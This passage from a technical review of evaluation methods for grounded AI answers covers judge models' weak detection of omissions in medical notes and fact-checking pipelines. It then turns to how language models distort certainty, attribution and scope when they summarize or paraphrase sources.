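| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The first four designs did not instruct the judge to look for omissions, so they were bound to score poorly on them. The other four included that instruction, but the best of them still scored only 0.634.

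None of the eight designs was usable on single notes. The two yes-or-no designs that checked completeness caught more than 40% of the notes with omissions but also flagged about 32% of the clean ones. A different threshold would not have helped much, because the eight designs had an AUROC between 0.503 and 0.575 for omissions. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty note scores worse than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

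The result depends partly on the judge model. With a Gemini model as the judge, two of the designs scored 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, and 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content. In each of three runs, the better of the two caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged no more than 3.6% of the clean ones. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the model or from the extra reasoning. Either way, the results from the eight designs don't justify concluding that judges can't detect omissions. The difference in scores between omissions and added or altered content is the more robust finding.

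Unlike judge models, people may catch omissions about as well as they catch factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. That study used a different task and different texts, so the comparison with judge models is only suggestive.

### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

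The table includes three of the obvious remedies: asking the judge about completeness, requesting a score, and asking eight times. Each raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. On single notes, they mainly changed how readily the judge flagged a note.

MEDEC is a set of medical texts in which physicians have labelled factual errors, and it contains no omissions. When the prompt also asked whether the text was complete, the judge's detection rate rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.8, so the judge was flagging more texts overall without getting better at distinguishing texts with errors from texts without them.

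The fourth remedy was to change the wording. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and one of the judges they tested was the faithfulness judge that Composo uses in production. Its prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". They compared three versions:

| Treatment of omissions in the prompt | Paired, omissions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
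|---|---|---|---|
| Says that omissions are not errors | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Does not mention omissions | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Tells the judge to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line did not help, but telling the judge to report omissions nearly doubled detection without changing the false-alarm rate. This was an exception to the general pattern. The judge still missed three quarters of the notes with omissions, and its false-alarm rate was above the 10% limit. The original line makes sense only if the judge is meant to measure support alone.

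The last remedy was to improve the prompt automatically with an optimizer called GEPA. It repeatedly runs the judge, has a second model rewrite the prompt based on the judge's mistakes, and keeps rewrites that score better. None of the gains held up on new consultations. One rewritten prompt gained 0.052 in paired discrimination on the notes used to select it but scored 0.023 below the original on new notes.

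One of the prompts that GEPA produced did contain a useful idea, which was to have the judge list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. Listing the facts takes space, but the judge had been limited to short answers without reasoning.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

A judge model can answer a specific question, such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?", by reading the note. The general question "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing in particular to look for. Fox and colleagues tested two methods that replace the general question with many specific ones.

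In one pipeline, a model first extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note, so gaps in the note can't influence the list. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest. Another model call then checks whether each remaining fact is in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other method is GEPA's list-first prompt, run as a single call with plenty of room for reasoning. The judge lists the facts, checks them and gives the note a score. Any score below 10 out of 10 counts as a flag.

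| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection rate, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

The single call finds more omissions than the pipeline for about a tenth of the price, but its figures come from a majority vote over three runs. Individual runs caught 38.6% to 41.0% of the omissions, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and its flags are easier to act on because each names a fact that a doctor can check without rereading the whole note.

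The pipeline's rule, which flags a note if any critical fact is absent, detects omissions much better than an ordinary coverage score. With about 38 facts per list, one missing fact lowers coverage by less than three percentage points. Average coverage was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with omissions, so it is hard to set a threshold that separates them. On notes set aside for testing, a coverage threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The pipeline's rule, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate. Coverage is a reasonable way to compare systems over many answers, but it can hide an important omission in a single answer.

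Fox and colleagues chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, which usually makes a method look better than it is. But the rules held up on further data. The pipeline caught 27.8% of the omissions in notes they had not used to choose its rule.

The pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered content, compared with 0.978 for the single call, so the pipeline does not replace a faithfulness check. As with nuggets, a fact can count as present even if the note changes how certain it is.

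### Which part of the method helps

The list might help by itself, or the gain might come from giving a verdict on each fact, or simply from more computation. Fox and colleagues separated these by changing one thing at a time on the 131 omission pairs they had set aside:

| What the judge does | Reasoning | Paired, omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the note one overall score | Off | 0.570 |
| Gives one overall score, with the list of facts in the prompt | Off | 0.634 |
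| Gives one overall score | High | 0.670 |
| Gives one overall score, with the list of facts in the prompt | High | 0.699 |
| Gives a verdict on each listed fact | Off | 0.786 |

The list alone raised the result by 0.064, about a third of the 0.216 difference between the first and last rows. The separate verdicts seem to account for the rest. Extra reasoning helped, but a judge with both the list and extra reasoning still scored lower than one that gave a verdict on every fact. Some of these figures come from a single run, and repeated runs of the first design varied from 0.508 to 0.603, so the exact shares are uncertain.

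Results from two other judges support the same conclusion. One split its assessment into general criteria without listing any facts, and it scored only 0.568 on the full evaluation set. Another answered a checklist of about 25 items drawn from the transcript and scored 0.647. A simple method modelled on RAGAS checked about 62 facts per consultation and scored 0.817, but it was useless in practice because it flagged every note that omitted any of these facts, including 98.7% of the clean notes.

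The evidence for the single call is weaker. Fox and colleagues present it as a second, independent route to the same solution, because the optimizer found the list-first instruction without being told about the pipeline. But with the same amount of reasoning, the ordinary prompt did as well on paired discrimination (0.670, against 0.669 for the list-first prompt). With the list-first prompt, nearly all clean notes score exactly 10, which makes it easy to set a threshold, but nobody has tested whether the same happens with the ordinary prompt. The list-first prompt's results may therefore owe more to the extra reasoning than to the list.

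### Is the test circular?

The pipeline and the process used to build the test both start by having the same model list the facts in the transcript. The pipeline could therefore be succeeding because it reproduces the answer key, and it might do worse at finding the omissions a doctor would care about.

Fox and colleagues have three main replies. First, the RAGAS-style method used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, yet scored 0.801 on the same pairs, compared with 0.786 for the simpler version of the pipeline. Second, the model's lists contained almost everything on the human-written ones. Third, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judge designs gave different results, without knowing which method had produced which result, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

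The first two replies answer the concern about shared models and prompts well. They answer the broader objection less well, because the RAGAS-style method also checks a list and the test defines an omission as a fact missing from a list. A judge that applied a different but sensible standard for what belongs in a note would therefore still be at a disadvantage.

The physician's review is the only evidence from outside the test, and it is limited. The physician, Sebastian Fox, designed the study and is its lead author. The review covered only ten notes, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of disagreements on which the pipeline was right runs from 72% to 100%. The two methods disagreed on all ten notes, so the review can't show how often both were wrong.

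Fox also regraded ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags. Working blind, he rated only one critical. After a second look with more context, he rated six critical and considered all ten clinically important. By his standards, then, the pipeline tends to exaggerate severity. An independent clinician who tested the severity rubric gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and a neighbouring grade in the other three. But nobody outside the team has checked any judge's verdict on a note in this study.

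Composo also has a commercial interest, since it designed the pipeline. However, Fox and colleagues have released the note pairs, the prompts and the judges' outputs, so others can check most of the results. They acknowledge that the omission labels still need to be compared with independent clinicians' judgements, and name this as the first task for future work.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

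Both methods work best when a fact has disappeared completely. The single call detected 53.3% of these omissions and 27.9% of omissions where a fragment of the fact remained. When the note still contained a full restatement elsewhere, the single call detected 4 of 57 omissions, no better than its false-alarm rate, and the pipeline detected none.

It is debatable whether these should count as failures. Coverage counts a fact wherever it appears in the note, so by that measure a judge is right not to report an omission. Fox and colleagues reply that a fact's place in a medical note matters. In their examples, the surviving statement was usually under a different heading. One note no longer recorded an important finding in the examination section, though the doctor's conclusions still referred to it. A colleague who read only the examination section would think the examination was normal.

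They suggest measuring coverage section by section, so that a fact in the wrong section would count as missing from the right one. That makes sense for documents with fixed sections, but in short answers, like those about the bridge, stating a fact once anywhere is normally enough.

### What a flag is worth

Detection and false-alarm rates don't directly show how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common omissions are. If p is the share of notes with an omission, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

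- Share of flags that are right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 30% of notes have an omission. Out of 1,000 notes, 300 then have one and 700 do not:

| Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 74 | 19 | 80% | 226 |
| Single call | 111 | 43 | 72% | 189 |
| Best of the eight designs | 25 | 46 | 35% | 275 |

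A flag from either of the first two methods is well worth following up, but one from the best of the eight designs means little, because picking notes at random would be right 30% of the time.

The pipeline would pass 907 notes, and 226 of them (25%) would have an omission. Of the notes passed by the single call, 22% would have one. The rate among all notes is 30%, so a pass offers very little reassurance.

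Flags are also less reliable where omissions are rarer. If only 5% of notes had an omission, about 32% of the pipeline's flags and 24% of the single call's would be correct. The pipeline's false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on three false alarms among 112 clean notes. The rate's confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, so the 80% in the table could be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

Real notes are even harder to check. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. An earlier review had verified an omission in 87 of them. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of these 87 notes and the single call flagged 85.1%, but their false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. If 30% of notes had an omission, only about half of the flags would be correct at those rates. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed, so the true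 false-alarm rates could be lower.

With its threshold reset for these notes, the single call caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, fairly close to its original performance. A company that adopts either method should therefore expect to set the threshold on its own notes, which requires people to check some of them first. The content of the pipeline's flags transferred better than its threshold. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it named that omission about three quarters of the time, according to a rough word-matching check.

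### Changing the source and watching the summary

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) presents a more recent method that works without querying a judge model. It changes a fact in the source and measures whether the existing summary becomes less likely.

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, so a model that receives the bridge report followed by a summary can calculate how likely that exact summary is. If the report is edited to say that the bridge is closed to buses instead of trucks, a summary that mentions the closure to trucks no longer matches it and becomes less likely. The probability of Answer A, which never mentions the closure, should change much less.

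The score is the average log-probability per token with the original source, minus the same average with the edited source. A large drop suggests that the summary states the fact, and a small drop suggests that the summary omits it. The method averages over up to three replacements to avoid relying on one.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested judge models on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a particular detail, and the other left it out or made it vaguer, as when "nearly three quarters" of schools became "a large share". Four fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, achieved an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. The best alternative, a classifier that checked whether the summary entailed the detail, reached 0.640. Several of the other alternatives were simplified versions of published methods, so the comparison may overstate COVERAGE-TRACE's advantage.

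The method responds to the right fact. With a single replacement per fact, the AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779, but it fell to between 0.533 and 0.553 when the researchers paired summaries with edits meant for other examples. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it, and deleting an unrelated passage had almost no effect.

But the method also responds to wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source preserves its meaning but can make a summary that uses "simple" less likely. In one example, this change reversed the order of the two summaries. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of such rewordings, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. These figures use one replacement per fact and exclude four pairs that had no usable rewording. Much of the original signal evidently came from words that the summary shared with the source.

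The test set is also small, and 12 of the 80 pairs had construction errors, though leaving them out changed the results little. The method needs token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. Like the nugget scorers, it also needs someone to decide beforehand which facts to test. It is best suited to summaries that stay close to the wording of their source. If an answer about the bridge said that heavy vehicles must take another route, the method might treat the truck closure as missing.

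## Dropped hedges and the measurement of certainty

When answer C changes "may need replacing" to "will need replacing", it still covers every topic in the bridge report, so a search for missing facts is likely to pass it. A support check can flag the sentence, but scores it the same as an outright invention. To detect a change in certainty, a program has to compare how firmly the source and the answer state the same claim. Some researchers link each hedge to the claim it modifies and check whether its strength changes. Others compare the two texts directly and ask which one sounds more certain.

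### Linking each hedge to a claim

Hedges matter in medicine because a doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but start treatment for "pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, June 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,200 clinical documents, 200 of each of six types, including radiology findings, discharge diagnoses and pathology reports.

A program searched the documents for 91 cues, such as "likely" and "cannot exclude", and linked each one to the condition it describes. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", for example, the cue is "cannot be excluded" and the target is "pulmonary embolism". The program follows fixed rules. Du and colleagues avoided using a language model for this step because it would then have produced the labels for a test of language models. The benchmark contains 9,184 pairs, and the cue places each pair at one of five levels:

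| Level | Example cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "suggests" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Not asserted, only to be checked | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 |

Three models then rewrote the documents in two ways, as a short handoff summary for another clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. For each pair, the scoring program looked for the target in the new text and, if it was there, compared its level of certainty with the original. This gives five rates:

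| Rate | What it counts | Share of | Result with a basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target retained | The condition still appears | All pairs | 33% to 55% |
| Uncertainty retained | The level is the same | Retained pairs | 34% to 46% |
| Certainty assertion | The cue is gone and the condition is stated as definite | Retained pairs | 38% to 45% |
| Partial certainty | The level moves towards certainty but stops short of definite | Retained pairs | 4% to 6% |
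| Over-hedging | The level moves away from certainty | Retained pairs | 1% to 2% |

The target retained rate resembles coverage, and the other four rates describe what happened to the certainty of the retained items. Multiplying the first two rates gives the share of all items that were retained with their certainty unchanged. For Claude Haiku's patient versions, that share is 11% (0.328 × 0.336). The remaining 89% is not an error rate, because some of the missing items probably didn't belong in a short text, but a patient would still see few of the original hedges.

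The guarded prompt told the models to use only the source, add no new diagnoses, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. It helped in every case:

| Task and model | Level kept, basic | Level kept, guarded | Became definite, basic | Became definite, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Summary, gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
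| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

The gains were larger for summaries than for patient versions. Improving the patient versions matters more for safety, because patients are less able than clinicians to notice that a diagnosis sounds too firm.

Models seem to recognize hedges better than they preserve them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini for the certainty level of single snippets, it chose the right one 78% of the time. It was best at recognizing that a condition was absent and worst at "possibly present", which is easy to confuse with the neighbouring levels. When asked to rank five statements by certainty, it got the whole order right in 48% of cases. Both figures are well above the rate at which Gemini kept the levels when it rewrote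 a document.

BERTScore, a similarity score that matches words with similar meanings, did not reveal the changes in certainty. It was about 82% in all conditions, even though the guarded prompt changed the share of preserved certainty levels by up to 19 percentage points. Losing one "possible" among hundreds of words hardly affects such a score.

### Errors in the matching

The rates depend on how accurately the program identified cue-target pairs. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged the cue and target correct in 82% of them on average, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.61). If the program linked a cue to the wrong condition in the source, a faithful rewrite could look like a distortion. The comparison between the two prompts is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same faulty pairs affect both.

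A program that recognizes only listed cues could also miss a hedge in the rewritten text, such as "we can't be sure yet" in a plain-language version, and count it as dropped. The four rates for retained pairs add up to only 84% to 92% with the basic prompt, so some pairs fall outside all four categories. About 35% of the pairs are denials such as "no pneumonia", which contain no hedge to lose. The 38% to 45% that became definite is therefore not quite the share of hedges the models dropped.

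A more basic limitation is that the scale has no level for "certainly present". A plain statement such as "the patient has pneumonia" contains no cue, so the program never creates a pair for it. Applied to the bridge report, the method would find one pair, the "may" attached to replacing the deck. It would flag answer C, which drops that cue, but not answer B, which adds "may" to the cause of the cracks, because the report states that cause without a cue and so gives the method nothing to compare.

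The over-hedging rate of 1% to 2% therefore covers changes such as "likely" becoming "possible". It does not measure how often models soften definite positive statements. The guarded prompt hardly changed this rate, but an instruction to preserve uncertainty might still lead a model to add hedges to firm diagnoses, and this benchmark would not detect them.

### Asking which text sounds more certain

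Belem and colleagues measure changes in both directions and don't need a list of cues. Suppose that c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. Then:

- Certainty difference (δ) = c(rewritten text) − c(source text)
- Certainty distortion = pairs of texts with δ ≠ 0 ÷ all pairs of texts

The difference is positive when the rewritten text sounds more certain, as in answer C, and negative when it sounds less certain, as in answer B. Both count as distortion, and Belem and colleagues also report the two directions separately.

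A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, compares the source with the rewritten text instead of calculating c for each. It receives them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which. It explains its reasoning and then chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

Judge models can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped. If it prefers the same text both times but more strongly once, the weaker verdict counts. If it prefers different texts, the pair counts as a tie. On the scientific texts, between 7% and 18% of pairs produced conflicting verdicts, depending on the task and on which model had rewritten the texts.

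To check the judge, the researchers recruited 138 people and kept the answers of the 129 who passed the quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs of texts from a set of 240. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People evidently differ about how certain a sentence sounds, even when comparing two versions of it.

Because people disagreed so much, Belem and colleagues used the average of everyone's answers as the standard, rather than any one person's. The judge's correlation with this average was 0.47 (Kendall's τ), compared with 0.34 for a typical person measured against the average of everyone else. So the judge is at least as good a guide to general opinion as another annotator would be. But 0.47 is too modest for a developer to rely on the judge's verdict about a single answer. All 240 pairs were scientific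 findings, so the check doesn't directly cover the study's radiology texts.

### Why scoring each text alone misses changes

A simpler approach would be to give each text a certainty score and subtract one score from the other. Belem and colleagues tried this on scientific findings. They had language models edit the findings to sound more, less or equally certain, while changing as little else as possible.

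Classifiers trained to score certainty detected the decreases but mostly missed the increases. On one classifier's scale from −2 to 2, the median change was −1.03 for sentences made less certain and only 0.04 for those made more certain, whose scores were already near the top. Another classifier gave "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis" a 0.997 probability of being certain, although "suggested" is a hedge. Changing the verb to "strongly support" raised the probability only to 0.999.

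GPT-5.4-nano had a similar problem. When it scored the certainty of each sentence separately from 0 to 1, the median difference was about zero. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model without a second text to compare has no reference point for greater certainty, so it gives "support" and "strongly support" the same score.

Direct comparison worked much better. With an early prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini identified 99 of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It was less reliable on 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, where it called 62 ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25, and reported an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4.

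Those last 13 pairs affect how to interpret any low distortion rate. If the judge reports changes in roughly one in eight of the pairs that have none, a measured rate of 12% could be mostly false positives, though a rate of 50% or more could not. The one-in-eight figure doesn't carry over exactly because the final prompt is different, and people also disagreed about many of the supposedly equal pairs.

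### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. The table shows the share of rewrites that changed the certainty in either direction:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
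|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

News style had the highest rates. Claude and Gemini tended to write that researchers "discovered" something, which drops the hedge and makes the finding sound settled. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of the sentences journalists had written about these findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different instructions and more context, but the models were apparently doing more than copying the habits of science news.

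Plain-language radiology had the lowest rates for four of the five models, whereas patient versions did worst in the clinical benchmark. The instructions may explain the difference, because Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, much as in the guarded prompt.

The rates also depend on what counts as a change. If only "clearly" more or less certain texts count, the rates for news style fall from 44–75% to 4–16%, so most of the changes the judge reported were slight.

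The direction of the changes held up better. In seven of the ten pairings of the five models with science and radiology, increases in certainty were 1.5 to 3 times as common as decreases. In the other three, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, and Llama lowered it more often on radiology. Among the clear changes in news style, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

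An uncertain sentence has more room to become firmer, and a firm one has more room to become weaker, so Belem and colleagues also compared equal numbers of uncertain and firm sentences. On the science texts, all models except GPT-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain findings sound more certain, and models made 20% to 50% of the most certain ones sound less certain. By this measure, softened claims like the one in answer B are fairly common, though strengthened claims are more common. The comparison does not show whether an added hedge was justified.

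Shortening explains some of the increases in certainty, since dropping "may" or "the evidence suggests" saves words. But for several models, certainty also rose in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length. Changing a verb, such as "indicates" to "proves", can make a claim firmer without changing its length, and a list of dropped hedges would miss this.

Larger models were not consistently better. In news style, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but rose slightly from GPT-5.4-nano to the full GPT-5.4. The models' own opinions also seemed to matter little. When Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with each scientific claim, the answers had almost no relation to whether certainty rose or fell.

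### Prompts that balance the errors

Belem and colleagues also tested adding instructions to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style.

The instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases close to balance, but about 40% of the texts still changed. An average over all rewrites would hide these changes, because a dropped hedge in one text cancels an added hedge in another. This cancellation doesn't help a user who reads only one of the answers, so a report on certainty should give increases and decreases separately instead of a single net figure.

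Greedy decoding chooses the most probable word at every step, which is meant to make output more predictable. It increased distortion by 9% to 20% in the scientific tasks, mostly towards greater certainty.

### Repeated paraphrasing

Text often goes through more than one model. A system may summarize a document, store the summary, and later write an answer from it. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

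Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but in radiology it kept growing. The share of Claude Haiku's texts that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain stayed about the same. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

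Each step in that chain is small, so a check that compares each version only with the previous one could pass the first change and miss the cumulative drift. A system that works in stages should therefore compare its final answer with the original document. The radiology texts had about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific ones, which gives models more to drop, but other differences between the texts could also explain the pattern.

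These tests all used single sentences. For whole documents, a model first has to find the part of the rewrite that matches each original claim. The measured distortion was 15% to 25% for academic abstracts and 2% to 5% for radiology reports. In the abstracts, there were 3 to 11 increases in certainty for every decrease. Belem and colleagues have not validated the document version against human judgements, so its results are weaker evidence than the sentence tests, although it is closer to how grounded systems work.

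### Certainty as one question among many

Some faithfulness judges include certainty in a longer list of questions. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 questions for judging summaries, grouped under five headings, one of which is certainty calibration. Of the six questions under that heading, four are only about whether the summary sounds more certain than the source, for example by omitting "may" or presenting a preliminary finding as established. Another is about whether probabilities match, which covers both overstated and understated certainty, and the last is about the attribution of claims.

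A similar list for retrieved evidence has no certainty heading. Two of its 30 questions mention added ambiguity or unsupported qualifiers.

The judge scores every question from 1 to 10 and averages the scores under each heading. A small trained model then turns the five averages into a verdict of faithful or not faithful. If a summary softened a claim and scored 1 on the question about probabilities but 10 on the other five certainty questions, its average for certainty would still be 8.5, and the verdict might not change.

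On questions answered from retrieved passages in four languages, the method had an average balanced accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 78.1% for the best alternative. This is a real improvement in judging overall faithfulness, but the human labels don't mark changes of certainty separately, so the figure is weak evidence of how many the judge caught. The scores for individual questions would be more useful for measuring this than the final verdict.

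### Opinions that become facts

An answer can also make a claim sound more certain by omitting who made it. Suppose the bridge report had included the sentence "the contractor believes that road salt made the cracks worse". The answer "road salt made the cracks worse" would present the contractor's opinion as fact, even though it dropped no "may" or "possibly".

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this in a test modelled on newsroom research. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

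Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and for Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites a passage for its statements. Most errors misrepresented the documents without inventing names or numbers. In some, a tool described a document's purpose or audience without basis in the text. In others, it turned an attributed opinion into a general statement, as when it presented a senator's view at a hearing as an undisputed fact about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes the tool added a hedge, such as "is seen as", but didn't say who held that view.

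The study is too small to give reliable rates. It covers one topic, relies on one researcher's labels, and doesn't count lost attributions separately. It is better evidence that these errors occur in all three tools and that existing categories don't fit them. Almost every error fell under "miscellaneous" in the published scheme that Hagar and colleagues adopted.

To detect these errors, a program that matches cues would need attributions such as "according to" and "the senator argued" on its list. It would also have to check that the answer names the right source, because an answer that credited the contractor's opinion to the inspectors would still contain an attribution but would give the claim more authority than it had.

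### When the source has two levels of certainty

All of these comparisons require a measure of how certain the source is, but a long source may state the same finding with different degrees of certainty in different places. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared a language model's assessments of how strong a paper's main result seemed, based on different parts of the paper. In some fields, the result usually seemed stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, and sometimes stronger than in the conclusion. The test used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher.

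A retrieval system may give the model only a paper's abstract. An answer that repeats the abstract's confident wording is then faithful to the text the model received, even if the paper's discussion section is more cautious. Testing the answer can't correct this, just as it can't correct for facts the search missed. If the system retrieves both sections, the evaluator has to decide which one sets the standard, and the same answer could pass under one reasonable choice and fail under the other.

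### Certainty and scope

Certainty is also easy to confuse with scope, meaning how many people, things or situations a claim covers. "The bridge's beams have cracks" sounds no more certain than "Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams", but it suggests a much bigger problem. Answer C covers the same deck and the same five years as the report, and changes only the certainty.

A rewrite can make a claim more certain and remove detail at the same time. In one of the radiology examples from Belem and colleagues, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size". Dropping "appears" makes the sentence more certain, and dropping "top" removes the information that the heart is at the upper end of the normal range. The judge rated the new sentence clearly more certain, but a score for certainty alone cannot show the lost detail.

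The distinction matters most when models summarize research, because a study of a few hundred patients can easily become a statement about everyone with the disease. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted three kinds of broad conclusion:

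- Generic statements, which apply a result to a whole group without saying how many, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- Present-tense statements of results, where the past tense would have limited the claim to the people studied
- Recommendations, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients", where the source only described a result

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion. The summaries had more, and asking for accuracy often made this worse:

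| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple prompt | Summaries with a broad conclusion, prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

For full medical articles, the study also included summaries by the expert writers of NEJM Journal Watch. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts.

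Not all of these conclusions were false. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the original text had made them, not whether the evidence justified them. The rates also depend on treating a change of tense as a broader claim, though some readers would accept "the drug reduces pain" as a fair summary of "the drug reduced pain". These models date from 2025 or earlier.

The results show why scope should be tested separately from certainty. "The drug may help patients with asthma" is a broad claim, so it could count as a generalization despite its hedge. Scope and certainty may also need different remedies. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, was associated with 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion in this study, whereas greedy decoding, which has a similar effect on randomness, increased changes in certainty.

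Newer models still exaggerate what research covers. In November 2026, Zyskind asked models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions (*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, 2026). The questions came from newly accepted papers that the models could not have seen. Of 43 claims that an earlier paper had covered the whole question or all but one main part of it, 34 were wrong because the paper differed from the question in several main parts.

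The models rejected 31 of those 34 claims when they checked the cited papers separately, using the full text where available. In a larger test on modified questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims (87%) and only 15 of 245 correct ones (6%), although the correct claims came from questions closer to the published work. A model that widens a claim while writing an answer can often detect the mistake when it compares the claim alone with its source.

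## Added hedges and when they are justified

The "may" that answer B adds to the cause of the cracks is an unsupported hedge, because nothing in the bridge report casts doubt on that cause. Real cases are often less clear, because a system can have good reasons to sound less certain than a passage it retrieved. A hedge in a grounded answer can express three kinds of doubt:

| Kind of doubt | What would justify it in the bridge example | Wording that expresses it |
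|---|---|---|
| The source's own uncertainty | The inspectors wrote that the deck may need replacing | "The deck may need replacing" |
| Conflict or a gap among the retrieved passages | A maintenance log blames road salt for the cracks | "The inspectors blame overloading, but the maintenance log blames road salt" |
| The model's doubt about its reading | The report is a poor scan and the cause is hard to make out | "The cause seems to be overloading, but the scan is unclear" |

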